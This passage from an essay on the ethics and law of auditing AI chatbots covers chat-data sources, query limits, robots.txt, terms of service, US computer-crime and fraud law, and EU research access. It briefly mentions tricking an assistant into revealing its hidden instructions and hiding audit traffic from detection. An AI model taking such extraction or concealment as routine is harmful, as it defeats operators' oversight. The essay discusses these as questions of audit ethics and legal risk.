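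Twenty-one sites sent the title of the conversation to a tracking company, and nine sent the user's exact message. This often happened because many chat sites summarize the user's request and use the summary as the web page's title, which tracking software routinely reads. The same software that picks up "Men's Running Shoes" on a shopping site can pick up a summary of someone's medical or legal problem on a chat site. You.com put the whole message in the page's address, where trackers could also read it.

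Many sites also sent the user's email address. Seven of the eight specialized sites that leaked titles sent both the conversation and the email address to the same company. One of them, AI Lawyer, put the title and the email address in a single request to Meta and in another to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Bekos and colleagues found all this without reading any real person's chats, so they could publish their traffic logs for others to check, which Mollaeefar's team could not safely do. They also reported the leaks to the companies. TheLawGPT fixed its settings in response, and ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question during the study.

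The method shows what a product does with a known message, but not what people tell it or how many of them a leak affects. The results also depend on how the researchers set up their tests. They used free accounts on websites from one location in the United States, and accepted every request for consent to tracking. A user in Europe who refuses tracking might see fewer leaks, and the mobile apps might behave differently. The paper's reviewers were also concerned about the small number of sessions. Accounts registered with Gmail addresses seemed to leak more than others, but the researchers could not confirm the difference because they ran only one session for each kind of account.

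### Paying people for their chats

Some questions need real conversations, and researchers can ask people for them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses donated conversations. The data company Measure Protocol recruited American users of ChatGPT and Gemini, who chose to contribute their histories and were paid. The data covers July to October 2025 and includes more than 1.1 million messages from 2,626 people. The researchers received it without names or other direct identifiers, limited access to authorized team members and published only aggregate results.

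Researchers studied about 84,000 conversations on finance and health for signs that an answer had been hard to follow, such as a user repeating a request or asking what the chatbot meant. Users tended to repeat themselves less when short answers used a more varied vocabulary, but this difference shrank as answers got longer. The researchers could hardly have discovered this with invented messages, because they would have had to make up the users' confusion too.

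Donation can also avoid part of the problem that Yan and colleagues raise about people who know they are being observed, because a study cannot influence chats that users wrote before they heard of it. The study can still affect who takes part, since people with the most to hide are probably the least willing to sell their histories, and payment may attract those who need the money. More than 95 percent of the conversations in the finance and health analysis came from ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about other products.

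WildChat's users agreed to have their logs kept in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 2.9 percent in ShareChat. The offer of free access attracted a particular group of users, and part of the gap may arise because people avoid sharing their worst chats, so neither figure describes chatbot users in general.

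| Source of chats | What researchers can learn | Main bias | Did the users agree to research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own accounts | What a product does with a known message | Invented messages and a few chosen settings | No other users take part |
| Paid donation | How people use chatbots over weeks or months | Leaves out people unwilling to sell their chats | Yes |
| Free access in return for logs | How people use the chatbot on offer | Attracts people who want free or anonymous access, and they know about the logging | Yes |
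| Shared links | What people write in chats they later share | Leaves out chats that nobody shared | No |

Donation is the best of these sources for most questions about real use, because researchers can describe and partly measure its bias, for example by comparing donors with the general population. However, donors cannot consent on behalf of the people they write about, such as a spouse they are divorcing. Removing the donor's name does not protect the spouse, so researchers who accept donated chats should also remove details about other people before anyone reads them.

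## How many queries are acceptable

Invented questions protect users' privacy, but the company's servers still have to answer them. A test query can do four kinds of harm, and spacing queries out reliably prevents only the first.

| Harm | What it depends on | Does a rate limit reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | How many requests arrive at once | Yes |
| Computing cost | The total number and length of answers | Only if the team also sends fewer queries |
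| Distorted usage counts or rankings | The total sent to each product | No |
| Contact with real people | How many queries reach a person | No, it only spreads out the interruptions |

A thousand questions in one minute could slow a small developer's chatbot for everyone, while the same thousand over a week would probably go unnoticed. Spreading them out does little to reduce the company's computing costs, because each answer costs about the same whenever it is generated. Auditors who use an API usually pay for each answer. On a free account the company pays, and on a flat subscription a heavy user may cost the company more than the fee.

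Test questions can also make a little-used assistant look popular, and sending them more slowly does not prevent this because usage counts depend on the total. If the service counts conversations rather than questions, auditors could ask several questions in each conversation, but earlier questions might affect later answers. It is usually better to send each little-used assistant only a few questions.

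Some customer service bots pass difficult conversations to an employee, and a company may have staff review messages from users who seem to be in danger. An auditor who poses as a suicidal user fifty times could make staff review fifty false emergencies. Auditors should find out beforehand whether a product sends conversations to staff, and end the test before a person has to step in.

### Load on other people's websites

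AI search tools fetch web pages to answer questions, so an audit of one company's product can burden unrelated sites. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured this traffic by setting up two websites, asking AI tools about their pages and recording every request that arrived. The median question led to one request from OpenAI's or Anthropic's tool and six from xAI's. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, xAI's tool followed 57 to 77 redirects. None of the tools obeyed Retry-After, a server's instruction to wait a stated time before the next request.

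At xAI's median of six requests per question, 1,200 questions about different pages on one small site would generate about 7,200 requests to that site. Repeated questions about the same page may add fewer requests, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all store and reuse pages. Auditors can avoid most of this load on other people's sites by pointing the tools at pages on their own servers, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments. This works for studying how a tool reads a page, but not which sources it chooses.

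Advertisers can lose money too. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), a study of web tracking, notes that ads shown to a crawler use up part of an advertiser's budget. Its crawlers visited each page only once, so the researchers considered the harm minor.

### The limits auditors report

Wang and colleagues set a cap of 150 queries in any three hours, with a two-hour pause after reaching a service's limit. This allows up to 1,200 queries a day, but their ethics section does not specify whether the cap applied to each account or to the whole team. If it applied to each account, the team's eleven accounts could together send up to 13,200 queries a day.

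*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimated how many websites consist mostly of AI-written text. Its crawler requested at most one page a minute from any site and stopped after 640 page visits per site. At that rate, it would finish with even the largest site in under eleven hours. It gave up after three connection errors in a row, and its name included a link to a page with the team's contact details.

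These two speeds are nearly the same but impose different burdens. Loading a web page takes far less computing than generating a chatbot's answer, but a hobbyist's website also has far less capacity than ChatGPT. The cap of 640 visits protects small sites better than the one-minute delay because it limits the total.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest*, the audit of Reddit's AI search, describes its querying as rate-limited but gives no figure. The team asked 10,000 questions three times, in rounds about five hours apart. If each round took the full five hours, the team sent between 1,000 and 2,000 questions an hour, depending on whether it ran its two groups of communities separately. That is at least 20 times the rate of 150 in three hours. Reddit can probably handle it, but the example shows how little readers can learn from the word "rate-limited". Auditors should publish their rate, their total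 and the number of accounts they used.

### What robots.txt asks

Researchers who crawl websites often cite robots.txt as their standard of good behavior. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard known as RFC 9309, explain how a crawler should use the file:

1. It requests the file from the site before visiting other pages.
2. It looks for rules addressed to its own name. If there are none, it follows the rules for all crawlers.
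3. It compares each address it wants to visit with the rules, and the most specific matching rule wins.
4. If the file does not exist, the crawler may visit anything. If a server error prevents the crawler from reading the file, it must assume that the whole site is off limits.

The last rule keeps crawlers away from a server that is already in trouble. Otherwise the standard does little to limit load, because its rules cover which addresses a crawler may visit, not how often. Some sites add a Crawl-delay line, which sets how many seconds crawlers should wait between requests. The standard doesn't define this line, and crawlers may ignore it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, respected these delays but capped them at ten seconds, even for sites that requested longer ones.

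Robots.txt is only a request, so crawlers can ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested real bots against increasingly strict files, including one that asked for a 30-second delay and one that closed the site to most bots, and found that compliance was selective. Among the AI search tools that Chen and colleagues tested through APIs, Anthropic's almost always read robots.txt before fetching a page, while they saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's or xAI's. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" when a user's question prompts the visit. An auditor who obeys robots.txt can therefore still, by querying a tool that never reads the file, cause that tool to visit sites.

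### Should researchers obey it?

Researchers have reason to obey the file because it is often the only statement of the owner's wishes a crawler can read, and obeying it usually limits a study very little. He and Govindan obeyed it for every page they fetched and still classified more than 18,000 sites from search results.

Obeying robots.txt is harder to defend in studies of what people encounter online. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared the web tracking that crawlers recorded with what 26 participants encountered on the same pages. Researchers doing such work could argue that robots.txt does not apply because their software imitates ordinary browsing and does not index pages. The standard only partly supports this argument. It mentions search engines as an example but defines crawlers broadly as automated clients, which would include research software.

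A stronger argument is that people visit the pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers, so leaving those pages out could bias the results. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers more. A study that followed those restrictions would overrepresent misinformation sites. But many of the rules name particular AI companies' crawlers, so they would not apply to a university's crawler with its own name.

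Owners also have trouble expressing what they want, because robots.txt identifies crawlers by name rather than purpose. An owner who wants to admit researchers but exclude AI companies has to know who runs each crawler. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a more detailed system, cites a warning that publishers trying to stop commercial training are also blocking archives and researchers. A ban may therefore be weak evidence that the owner objects to research.

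Some engineers want to strengthen these signals. One proposal would let publishers use robots.txt to object to AI-related crawling, and such objections could become legally binding in some countries. Another would let sites verify the identity of each bot. Tori Noble opposes these proposals in a June 2026 post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (*Tori Noble's Techdirt Profile*). She accepts that AI bots can slow sites or knock them offline, and welcomes efforts to stop overly aggressive ones. But she fears that site owners would use verified identities to admit only approved or paying bots and shut out researchers.

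Auditors should normally obey robots.txt on sites that don't belong to the company they are testing, because those sites' owners are not under examination and gain nothing from the visit. The company under test has a weaker claim to have its robots.txt obeyed, because a binding file would let it stop an audit by adding one line. Its concern about load still counts, but researchers can address that by making few visits. The eight main crawls by Sakib and colleagues made about 75,000 page visits across 2,000 popular sites over three months, an average of fewer than 40 per site. Researchers who decide not to follow robots.txt should make similarly few visits and explain the decision.

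### The rule of three

The number of queries an audit can justify also depends on how many its question requires. Suppose a team sends a chatbot 1,200 questions in a day and gets no dangerous answers. The chatbot may still give dangerous answers occasionally, so the team needs to know how high the failure rate could be.

Call the true failure rate *p*. The chance that one question gets a safe answer is 1 − *p*. If the questions are independent, the chance that all *n* questions get safe answers is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

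(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a team checks 1,200 answers and finds no failures, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/1,200, or 0.25 percent. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. If it had seen one failure, the bound would be about 0.4 percent.

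A bound of 0.25 percent may be too loose for a very popular product. To show that failures are no more common than 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 answers with no failures, which would take 25 days at 1,200 a day. Even then, a product that answers a billion prompts a day could fail 100,000 times a day.

The rule assumes that the queries are independent and representative of the use the auditor wants to describe. Repeated questions are not independent. If the 1,200 queries were 240 questions asked five times each, and the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same question, the team would have only 240 observations, and the upper bound would be five times higher, at 1.25 percent. The chat products Wang and colleagues tested were nearly that consistent, so repetition added fairly little information about how the products handle other questions.

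Reddit's AI search was less predictable. For questions from larger communities, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* found that 42 percent of pairs of runs used exactly the same sources, and about 90 percent of those pairs produced nearly identical text. The other pairs often shared few sources. The audit's 30,000 answers are therefore equivalent to between 10,000 and 30,000 independent observations. Repetition is still useful for measuring how much a product's answers vary, which is why the team did it.

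The questions must also resemble real use. Finding no problems in 1,200 polite requests for recipes does not show how the product handles medical advice. A company may also update its product several times during a 25-day audit. The result would then cover a mixture of versions, and the latest one might be worse than the average.

### Planning a smaller audit

Auditors can use the rule of three before they start. They decide what failure rate would matter, then send only as many queries as they need to rule it out.

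| Failure rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Time at 1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | About an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 7 years |

A team that only wants to show that a particular failure can happen may stop at the first clear case. If a study needs three million queries, the team should look for another method, such as asking the company for its records, because it could not finish at a considerate rate.

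Estimating how often a common failure occurs takes a fairly small sample. If about 30 percent of a store's assistants give poor answers, a random sample of roughly 320 assistants would estimate that share to within five percentage points. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many. The medical audit of the GPT Store tested 1,500 assistants, partly to cover the most popular ones, but a team interested only in the overall share could have tested far fewer.

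Choosing informative questions can reduce the number of queries even further. Wang and colleagues took their shortened set of general questions from Metabench, an existing selection of the most informative ones. Across seven chat products and five runs, this cut the number of queries from about one million to 30,000. At 1,200 queries a day, the full set would take more than two years and the shorter set 25 days. The shorter set was enough because they were comparing two ways of reaching a model on the same questions and did not need to reproduce the full benchmark scores.

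He and Govindan checked how many pages they needed to classify a website. Their method missed about 15 percent of the AI-written sites in its main test set when it used one page per site, and 1.5 percent when it used fifteen. They took most of their sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they could classify those sites without visiting them.

### Courtesy or concealment

Slow querying is also harder to detect, which Wang and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for the cap. A critic could say that researchers who call their restraint ethical are mainly trying not to get caught.

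The load is equally low whatever the motive, but the motive can affect whether the company has a chance to object. He and Govindan told site owners who was visiting and how to make contact. The crawler for *Is Misinformation More Open?* gave an email address where owners could ask to be left out. Wang and colleagues used new anonymous accounts and a fresh browser profile for each run, so a company would have found it hard to recognize the traffic as research.

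Concealment can have a scientific purpose. A fresh profile keeps earlier activity from affecting the answers, and a company that recognizes an auditor could give them better answers than its customers get. Detection also changes what researchers see. Sakib and colleagues found that websites refused standard automated browsers more often after the first page, while a version built to resist detection largely avoided this.

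Auditors may have good reason to hide which accounts are theirs during a test, but not afterward. Once the test ends, they can give the company the account names and dates so that it can remove the queries from its usage figures. They should also treat a rate limit as applying to the whole team, because spreading queries over twenty accounts to keep each under the cap conceals the volume of queries without reducing the load on the company.

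### Companies' fear of being copied

Another reason for companies to limit queries is that rivals can use the answers to copy a model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. An audit can look much the same to the company, even when the auditors mean well, because it may also involve new accounts sending thousands of unrelated questions and saving every reply.

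The risk that someone could use the answers to train a rival model is a fair reason to limit the number of queries, but a poor reason to forbid testing. Three hundred answers are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, and they would be of little use for training a rival model. Most of the questions that Wang and colleagues asked had multiple-choice or numerical answers, which would also be much less useful for training than the same number of long explanations. The 30,000 full answers in the Reddit audit would be more useful to someone copying the model.

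If auditors post tens of thousands of complete answers online, they can also create a new risk, because any developer can train on those answers without sending the company any queries. They can reduce this risk by publishing their questions, scores and a sample of answers, and sharing the rest with researchers who want to check the work.

A company that cites distillation as its reason for limiting queries should apply the same limit to everyone. If it lets ordinary customers send 2,000 questions a day, it can't plausibly claim that an auditor who sends 1,200 is a threat to its model. Whether its terms may ban automated queries altogether is a separate question.

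## Whether breaking terms of service makes an audit wrong

Auditors often break the terms of service of the products they test. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) observes that terms almost always prohibit using a website for anything except the transaction it offers. Many also ban automated queries or false account details. Some people think breaking such a rule is enough to make an audit wrong, and they have reasonable arguments.

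### Why terms might bind a researcher

The simplest argument against breaking terms of service is that the researchers promised to follow them, since someone on the team has to accept the terms to open a test account. People should normally keep their promises even when doing so becomes inconvenient, and researchers would object if a company broke its own privacy policy on the grounds that nobody reads it.

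The company also owns the service and could have kept it closed, so it can set conditions when it opens the service to the public. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Congressional Research Service's summary of a Supreme Court case on computer crime, describes a dissent in which three justices compared computers to land. They argued that someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose trespasses by using it for another.

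Finally, if researchers ignore terms they consider unjustified, data brokers and spammers can claim the right to do the same. A company that cannot tell researchers' accounts from the others may respond by demanding identity documents from everyone or hiding pages that used to be public.

### How much the promise weighs

The usual reply is that accepting terms is hardly a promise, because the company writes them alone and can change them later. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 ruling on whether breaking terms is a crime, Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called them "long, dense, and subject to change".

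This excuses ordinary users better than it excuses researchers, who often do read the terms. The professors in Judge Bates's case admitted that their study would violate the terms of service. Someone who reads a condition, clicks "I agree" and intends to break it has made an insincere promise, however long the document was. But that promise has less weight than one that both sides shaped, because a researcher who wants to know how a hiring site treats women must accept the site's terms or give up the question.

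Whether breaking a term makes an audit wrong depends largely on what the term protects. A ban on collecting other users' messages protects those users, and a cap on requests protects the servers. Researchers would have reason to respect both even without a contract. A ban on false profiles helps keep out fraudsters, but it also prevents anyone from testing whether a hiring site ranks women below men, because the test needs two profiles that differ only in sex. A company has a weak moral claim to compliance when complying would hide a fault from the people the fault harms.

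A contract may bind the researcher, but it cannot remove the interest that rejected job applicants, who never signed it, have in knowing why they were rejected. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed in a case about scraping, makes a legal version of this argument. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The civil liberties groups think it does when companies use bans on scraping against journalists and researchers who inform the public.

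The worry about imitation is harder to dismiss, because a company often cannot tell at the time who is behind an account. Researchers can at least follow a rule they would accept from others, which is to break a term only when an important question cannot be answered otherwise, keep the harm small, and tell the company afterward. A data broker who copies posts to sell them could not meet that standard. Commercial scrapers have also been operating without academics setting an example. Xiao and colleagues point out that many AI companies built their systems on scraped data and are now arguing in court about whether that was lawful.

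Breaking terms of service does not by itself make an audit wrong, but it requires a justification. A team that could get the same result without breaking them, by running a slower script or using its members' real names, should do so.

### Contract, law and ethics

A breach of contract, a breach of law and a moral wrong often occur together, but each can occur alone:

- **Breach of contract:** A team uses a script to send 300 invented medical questions to a chatbot over a day. It pays for the account, but the terms ban automation. The company could sue, although it would struggle to show a loss, and the team has wronged nobody.
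- **Breach of law:** A company that checks customers' ages invites researchers to find out whether its software can spot fake identity cards. The researchers make a convincing card and destroy it after the test. They have kept their agreement and cheated nobody, but they may have broken US laws on false identity documents, which cover making them as well as using them.
- **Moral wrong:** An American researcher finds a stranger's shared chat about a failing marriage through a search engine and quotes it in a talk. The researcher has no account, so accepted no terms, and probably broke no law. The stranger still has good reason to feel wronged.

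Xiao and colleagues report that many academics either ignore legal risk or assume that an ethics board's approval covers it. They recommend treating law and ethics as separate inquiries. A lawyer may not advise a client to commit a crime, but may advise an "efficient breach", breaking a contract because the result is worth the likely cost. Researchers can use the same reasoning to decide whether breaking the terms is worth the likely cost to them, but it doesn't establish whether doing so is fair to users.

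### Is it a crime?

American researchers have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a journalism organization challenged the law. By 2020 only one claim remained, from Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University.

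Wilson and Mislove wanted to test whether hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster rank candidates differently by race or sex. They planned to post fake jobs, create fake applicants and compare the rankings. Judge Bates held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. In his reading, people access a computer without authorization only if they bypass an identity check, such as a password. Wilson and Mislove would use passwords they had created and pay any fees. He wrote that treating every violation of a site's terms as a crime risked letting website owners decide what counts as a crime.

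The ruling leaves several questions open:

- It covers criminal liability, and Judge Bates noted that breaking terms may still have consequences in civil cases.
- He did not decide whether a company can withdraw permission by sending a researcher a letter.
- He did not decide whether someone may use false or borrowed business credentials to enter a restricted area.
- Because he read the law narrowly, he never reached the question of whether the First Amendment protects this research.

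The decision also doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court gave researchers firmer protection in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had searched a license-plate database for personal profit, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the CFAA does not punish people for having a bad purpose.

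This helps auditors when a term restricts why people may use a product. If any user may ask a chatbot about chest pain, someone who asks in order to grade the answer does not commit a crime under the CFAA just because the terms forbid testing. But in a footnote, the Court declined to say whether a contract can put information off limits or only technology can. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire on a work computer. Playing does not violate the CFAA if the employer only reserves the computer for business, but it conceivably might if the employer forbids opening the games folder at all. The Service also notes that much of the Court's opinion points against treating the second case as a violation.

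### Can the company sue?

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform. X claimed that CCDH's findings drove away advertisers and cost it millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024. Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024) reports that he applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end meritless suits over their speech, and refused to let X rewrite its claims.

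Rub explains why the contract claim failed in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. Judge Breyer found that nobody could have foreseen the loss of advertisers when the parties agreed to the terms in 2019. He also wrote that X wanted "to have it both ways", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). He thought X was trying to recover for damage to its reputation without suing for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH had published falsehoods.

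Judge Breyer did not rule that bans on scraping are invalid. Rub, a law professor, suggests that a company could probably solve the foreseeability problem by warning users about such losses in its terms. The free speech defense only helps people sued over what they published, so an auditor whose queries crashed a small chatbot might still have to pay for the damage. Xiao and colleagues say that a company can typically recover little or nothing unless its site was seriously damaged.

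X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists it as awaiting a decision. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, so researchers should not yet treat Judge Breyer's decision as settled law.

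X also lost to Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts and sells them. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup held that federal copyright law overrides X's ban on scraping. X does not own its users' posts, but it wanted to control who could copy them, and its ban applied even to copying that copyright law permits as fair use. X was willing to sell the same data, which suggested it mainly wanted payment. Rub considers this the more important ruling, because a company cannot avoid it by rewriting its terms.

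The ruling has limits too. Judge Alsup would not apply it to claims designed to protect users' privacy, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data*. Rub thinks a negotiated contract would also be harder to override than standard terms. In November 2024, Judge Alsup again rejected X's claims about scraping but let it pursue claims about how Bright Data had accessed its systems, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024). The Ninth Circuit may disagree with him. Rub points out that judges cite that court's decision in LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ as a reason to limit platforms' control of public information, although LinkedIn eventually won the dispute by enforcing its user agreement.

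The ruling's reasoning fits some AI audit data better than other data. Listings in the GPT Store resemble X's posts because outsiders wrote them, but a company could argue that the ruling does not cover a chatbot's answers, which outsiders did not write. The decision is also a poor guide to ethics, since it protects a business that sells people's posts at least as well as a university team that studies them.

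### When an AI agent does the browsing

Auditors can now run tests with AI agents, which raises the question of who is responsible for what an agent does. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from the site. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4, 2026.

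According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the CFAA or a similar California law.

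The case is still at an early stage, and the judges limited their conclusion to the facts before them. They said the result could differ for an agent that acts more independently or contacts a website directly. They also left open claims based on contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but stresses how narrow it is. In comments on the same post, blog owner Eric Goldman quotes a footnote stating that Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms.

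Under this reasoning, an auditor who sends such an agent to test a website is, like the customer, the one accessing the site, and remains bound by any terms they accepted. Goldman worries that people may incur serious liability through ordinary browsing if every site can enforce whatever terms it likes. But Goldman also notes that Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and that websites need some legal power to keep out attackers.

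These rulings do not protect auditors in other countries. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, discuss French law and warn that auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, if they have neither a legal right to audit nor the platform's permission. However, EU law now gives some researchers rights of access.

### Deceiving software and deceiving people

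Giving false information needs its own justification, because a lie can be wrong even if no contract forbids it. Xiao and colleagues break a deception into four parts: who deceives, how, whom they deceive, and why. When auditors use test accounts, the most important part is usually whom they deceive.

In one study that Xiao and colleagues describe, researchers ran eight invented Twitter accounts to see how the site's software chose posts for them. In another, 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 real Facebook users, who accepted the connections without knowing the accounts were fake. Unlike Twitter's software, those users could feel betrayed by the deception.

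| Who receives the false information | Example | What the auditors owe |
|---|---|---|
| Only software | An invented symptom typed into a chatbot | A clear account of the method in the published study |
| The company, through a form | A false name on a test account | Any fee, and disclosure after the test |
| An employee | A false request that someone must answer by hand | Few requests, and an explanation afterward |
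| Another user | A fake account that befriends people | Review by an ethics board, and debriefing |

An invented symptom is closer to a test input than to a lie, because nobody is expected to believe it. A false name is more serious because the company may use sign-up details to count its customers or trace abuse, even if no employee reads them. Researchers undo most of that harm if they pay for the account and later tell the company which one was theirs.

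Careful design can sometimes keep an audit from deceiving people. Wilson and Mislove promised to label every invented profile and job posting as fake. An employer who read the label would know to ignore the profile, while simple ranking software would treat it like any other. This may work less well on a hiring site that uses a language model to rank candidates, because the label could change the model's ranking. In a study of job ads on Facebook, another team posed as an advertiser but advertised only real jobs, so people who responded to the ads did not waste their time.

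### The precedent of housing and hiring tests

For decades, civil rights groups have used deception to detect discrimination. In a traditional paired test, two people of different races but similar age, appearance and qualifications ask about the same home or job. If a landlord shows the white tester an apartment and tells the black tester that it is taken, the difference is evidence of discrimination that neither tester could have found alone. In a Supreme Court brief in *Van Buren*, the ACLU argued that civil rights testing is needed online and that restrictive terms of service discourage it.

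*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces this work to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organizations and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination that was often still legal. Federal housing audits in the 1970s found discrimination against black renters and buyers across the country and influenced policy. Researchers later relied more on invented résumés, which are easier to control and to send in large numbers. To compare "Emily" with "Lakisha", researchers sent four résumés in reply to each of more than 1,300 job ads.

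Invented résumés also burden employers less than testers do, because reading a résumé takes far less time than interviewing a tester, who may also take a real candidate's place. Vecchione and colleagues note that research ethics may therefore require a study to stop at an early stage, even though it will miss any discrimination that happens later. AI auditors can apply the same principle by ending a test before an employee has to respond.

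This history supports the use of test accounts. If researchers may deceive a landlord to detect discrimination, deceiving software for the same purpose should be easier to justify. But the comparison fails in other ways.

Landlords do not usually make callers accept a contract before answering their questions, but a website can require users to accept its terms. The housing precedent therefore shows that deception can be justified, but not that researchers may break a promise. They need a separate argument for that, such as the public's interest in knowing what the broken term would have kept hidden.

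Discrimination is also an unusually serious harm. Testers in the 1970s helped enforce civil rights laws, and even those who worked before such laws existed were investigating whether people could find homes. An auditor cannot use the testers' justification to study a chatbot that recommends bland recipes, because bland recipes break no law and do no serious harm. The justification applies much better to an audit of a chatbot that screens job applicants.

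Many early audits were also joint projects with the communities that suffered discrimination. Community members helped design the studies and collect the data, which gave researchers some basis for claiming to act on their behalf. Vecchione and colleagues describe how social scientists moved away from this practice as they pursued larger and more controlled experiments. A team that invents a thousand users by itself uses the testers' method but may have no connection with the people it hopes to help.

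### When deception could be fraud

Xiao and colleagues became interested in fraud law while planning a study of commercial age checks. They wanted to see whether participants could fool the software with simple disguises and various identity cards. The team had taken care to avoid unauthorized access, but after working with a legal clinic they realized that fraud laws were a bigger obstacle.

The broadest of these is the federal law on wire fraud. A prosecutor has to show four things:

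1. The defendant deceived someone about something that mattered.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The deception used interstate electronic communication, which almost anything online can satisfy.
4. The scheme would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

The loss requirement should protect most chatbot audits, because a researcher who pays the normal price and asks for medical advice gets what any customer gets. However, the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property, so researchers who use deception to learn company secrets may still be at risk even if they make no money. An auditor who tricks an assistant into revealing its hidden instructions runs a greater risk than one who grades its answers.

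It is also unclear whether someone can defraud a computer. Prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud for downloading articles in bulk from JSTOR, a digital library. They argued that he had deceived its systems by changing his computer's network addresses. Swartz died before trial, so no jury decided whether this was fraud. Auditors who disguise their traffic to avoid a block should take the case seriously, even though Xiao and colleagues note that network addresses often change in ordinary use.

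Cases about undercover journalists are more encouraging for auditors. One federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against television reporters partly because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. Xiao and colleagues think the same reasoning may protect researchers who uncover misconduct. Protection that depends on finding misconduct is awkward, because auditors do not know in advance what they will find, and an audit that clears a product is just as legitimate.

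The Ninth Circuit drew a more useful distinction in reviewing an Idaho law against undercover investigations of food producers. It struck down the ban on lying to enter a facility but upheld the ban on lying to get a job there. Xiao and colleagues likewise advise researchers not to use deception to obtain anything of value. Opening twenty free accounts to avoid paying for a subscription is therefore harder to defend than buying one under a false name.

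Prosecutors may also charge researchers whose findings they dislike. Xiao and colleagues worry that a state requiring websites to check visitors' ages could use fraud laws against researchers who show that the checks do not work. A company's permission would remove much of the legal risk, but companies may attach conditions, such as a ban on publishing the results.

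## Legal rights of access and promises not to sue

Two arrangements let researchers study products without asking each company for permission every time. A law can give researchers a right to certain data, as the EU has done for its largest online services, or a company can promise not to sue or suspend people who test its product within published rules.

### Public and internal data under Article 40

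Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". Paragraph 12, usually written Article 40(12), requires these companies to let researchers have data that is publicly accessible in their online interfaces. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, lists five conditions. Researchers must:

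- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and that the amount is proportionate
- use the data only for that research

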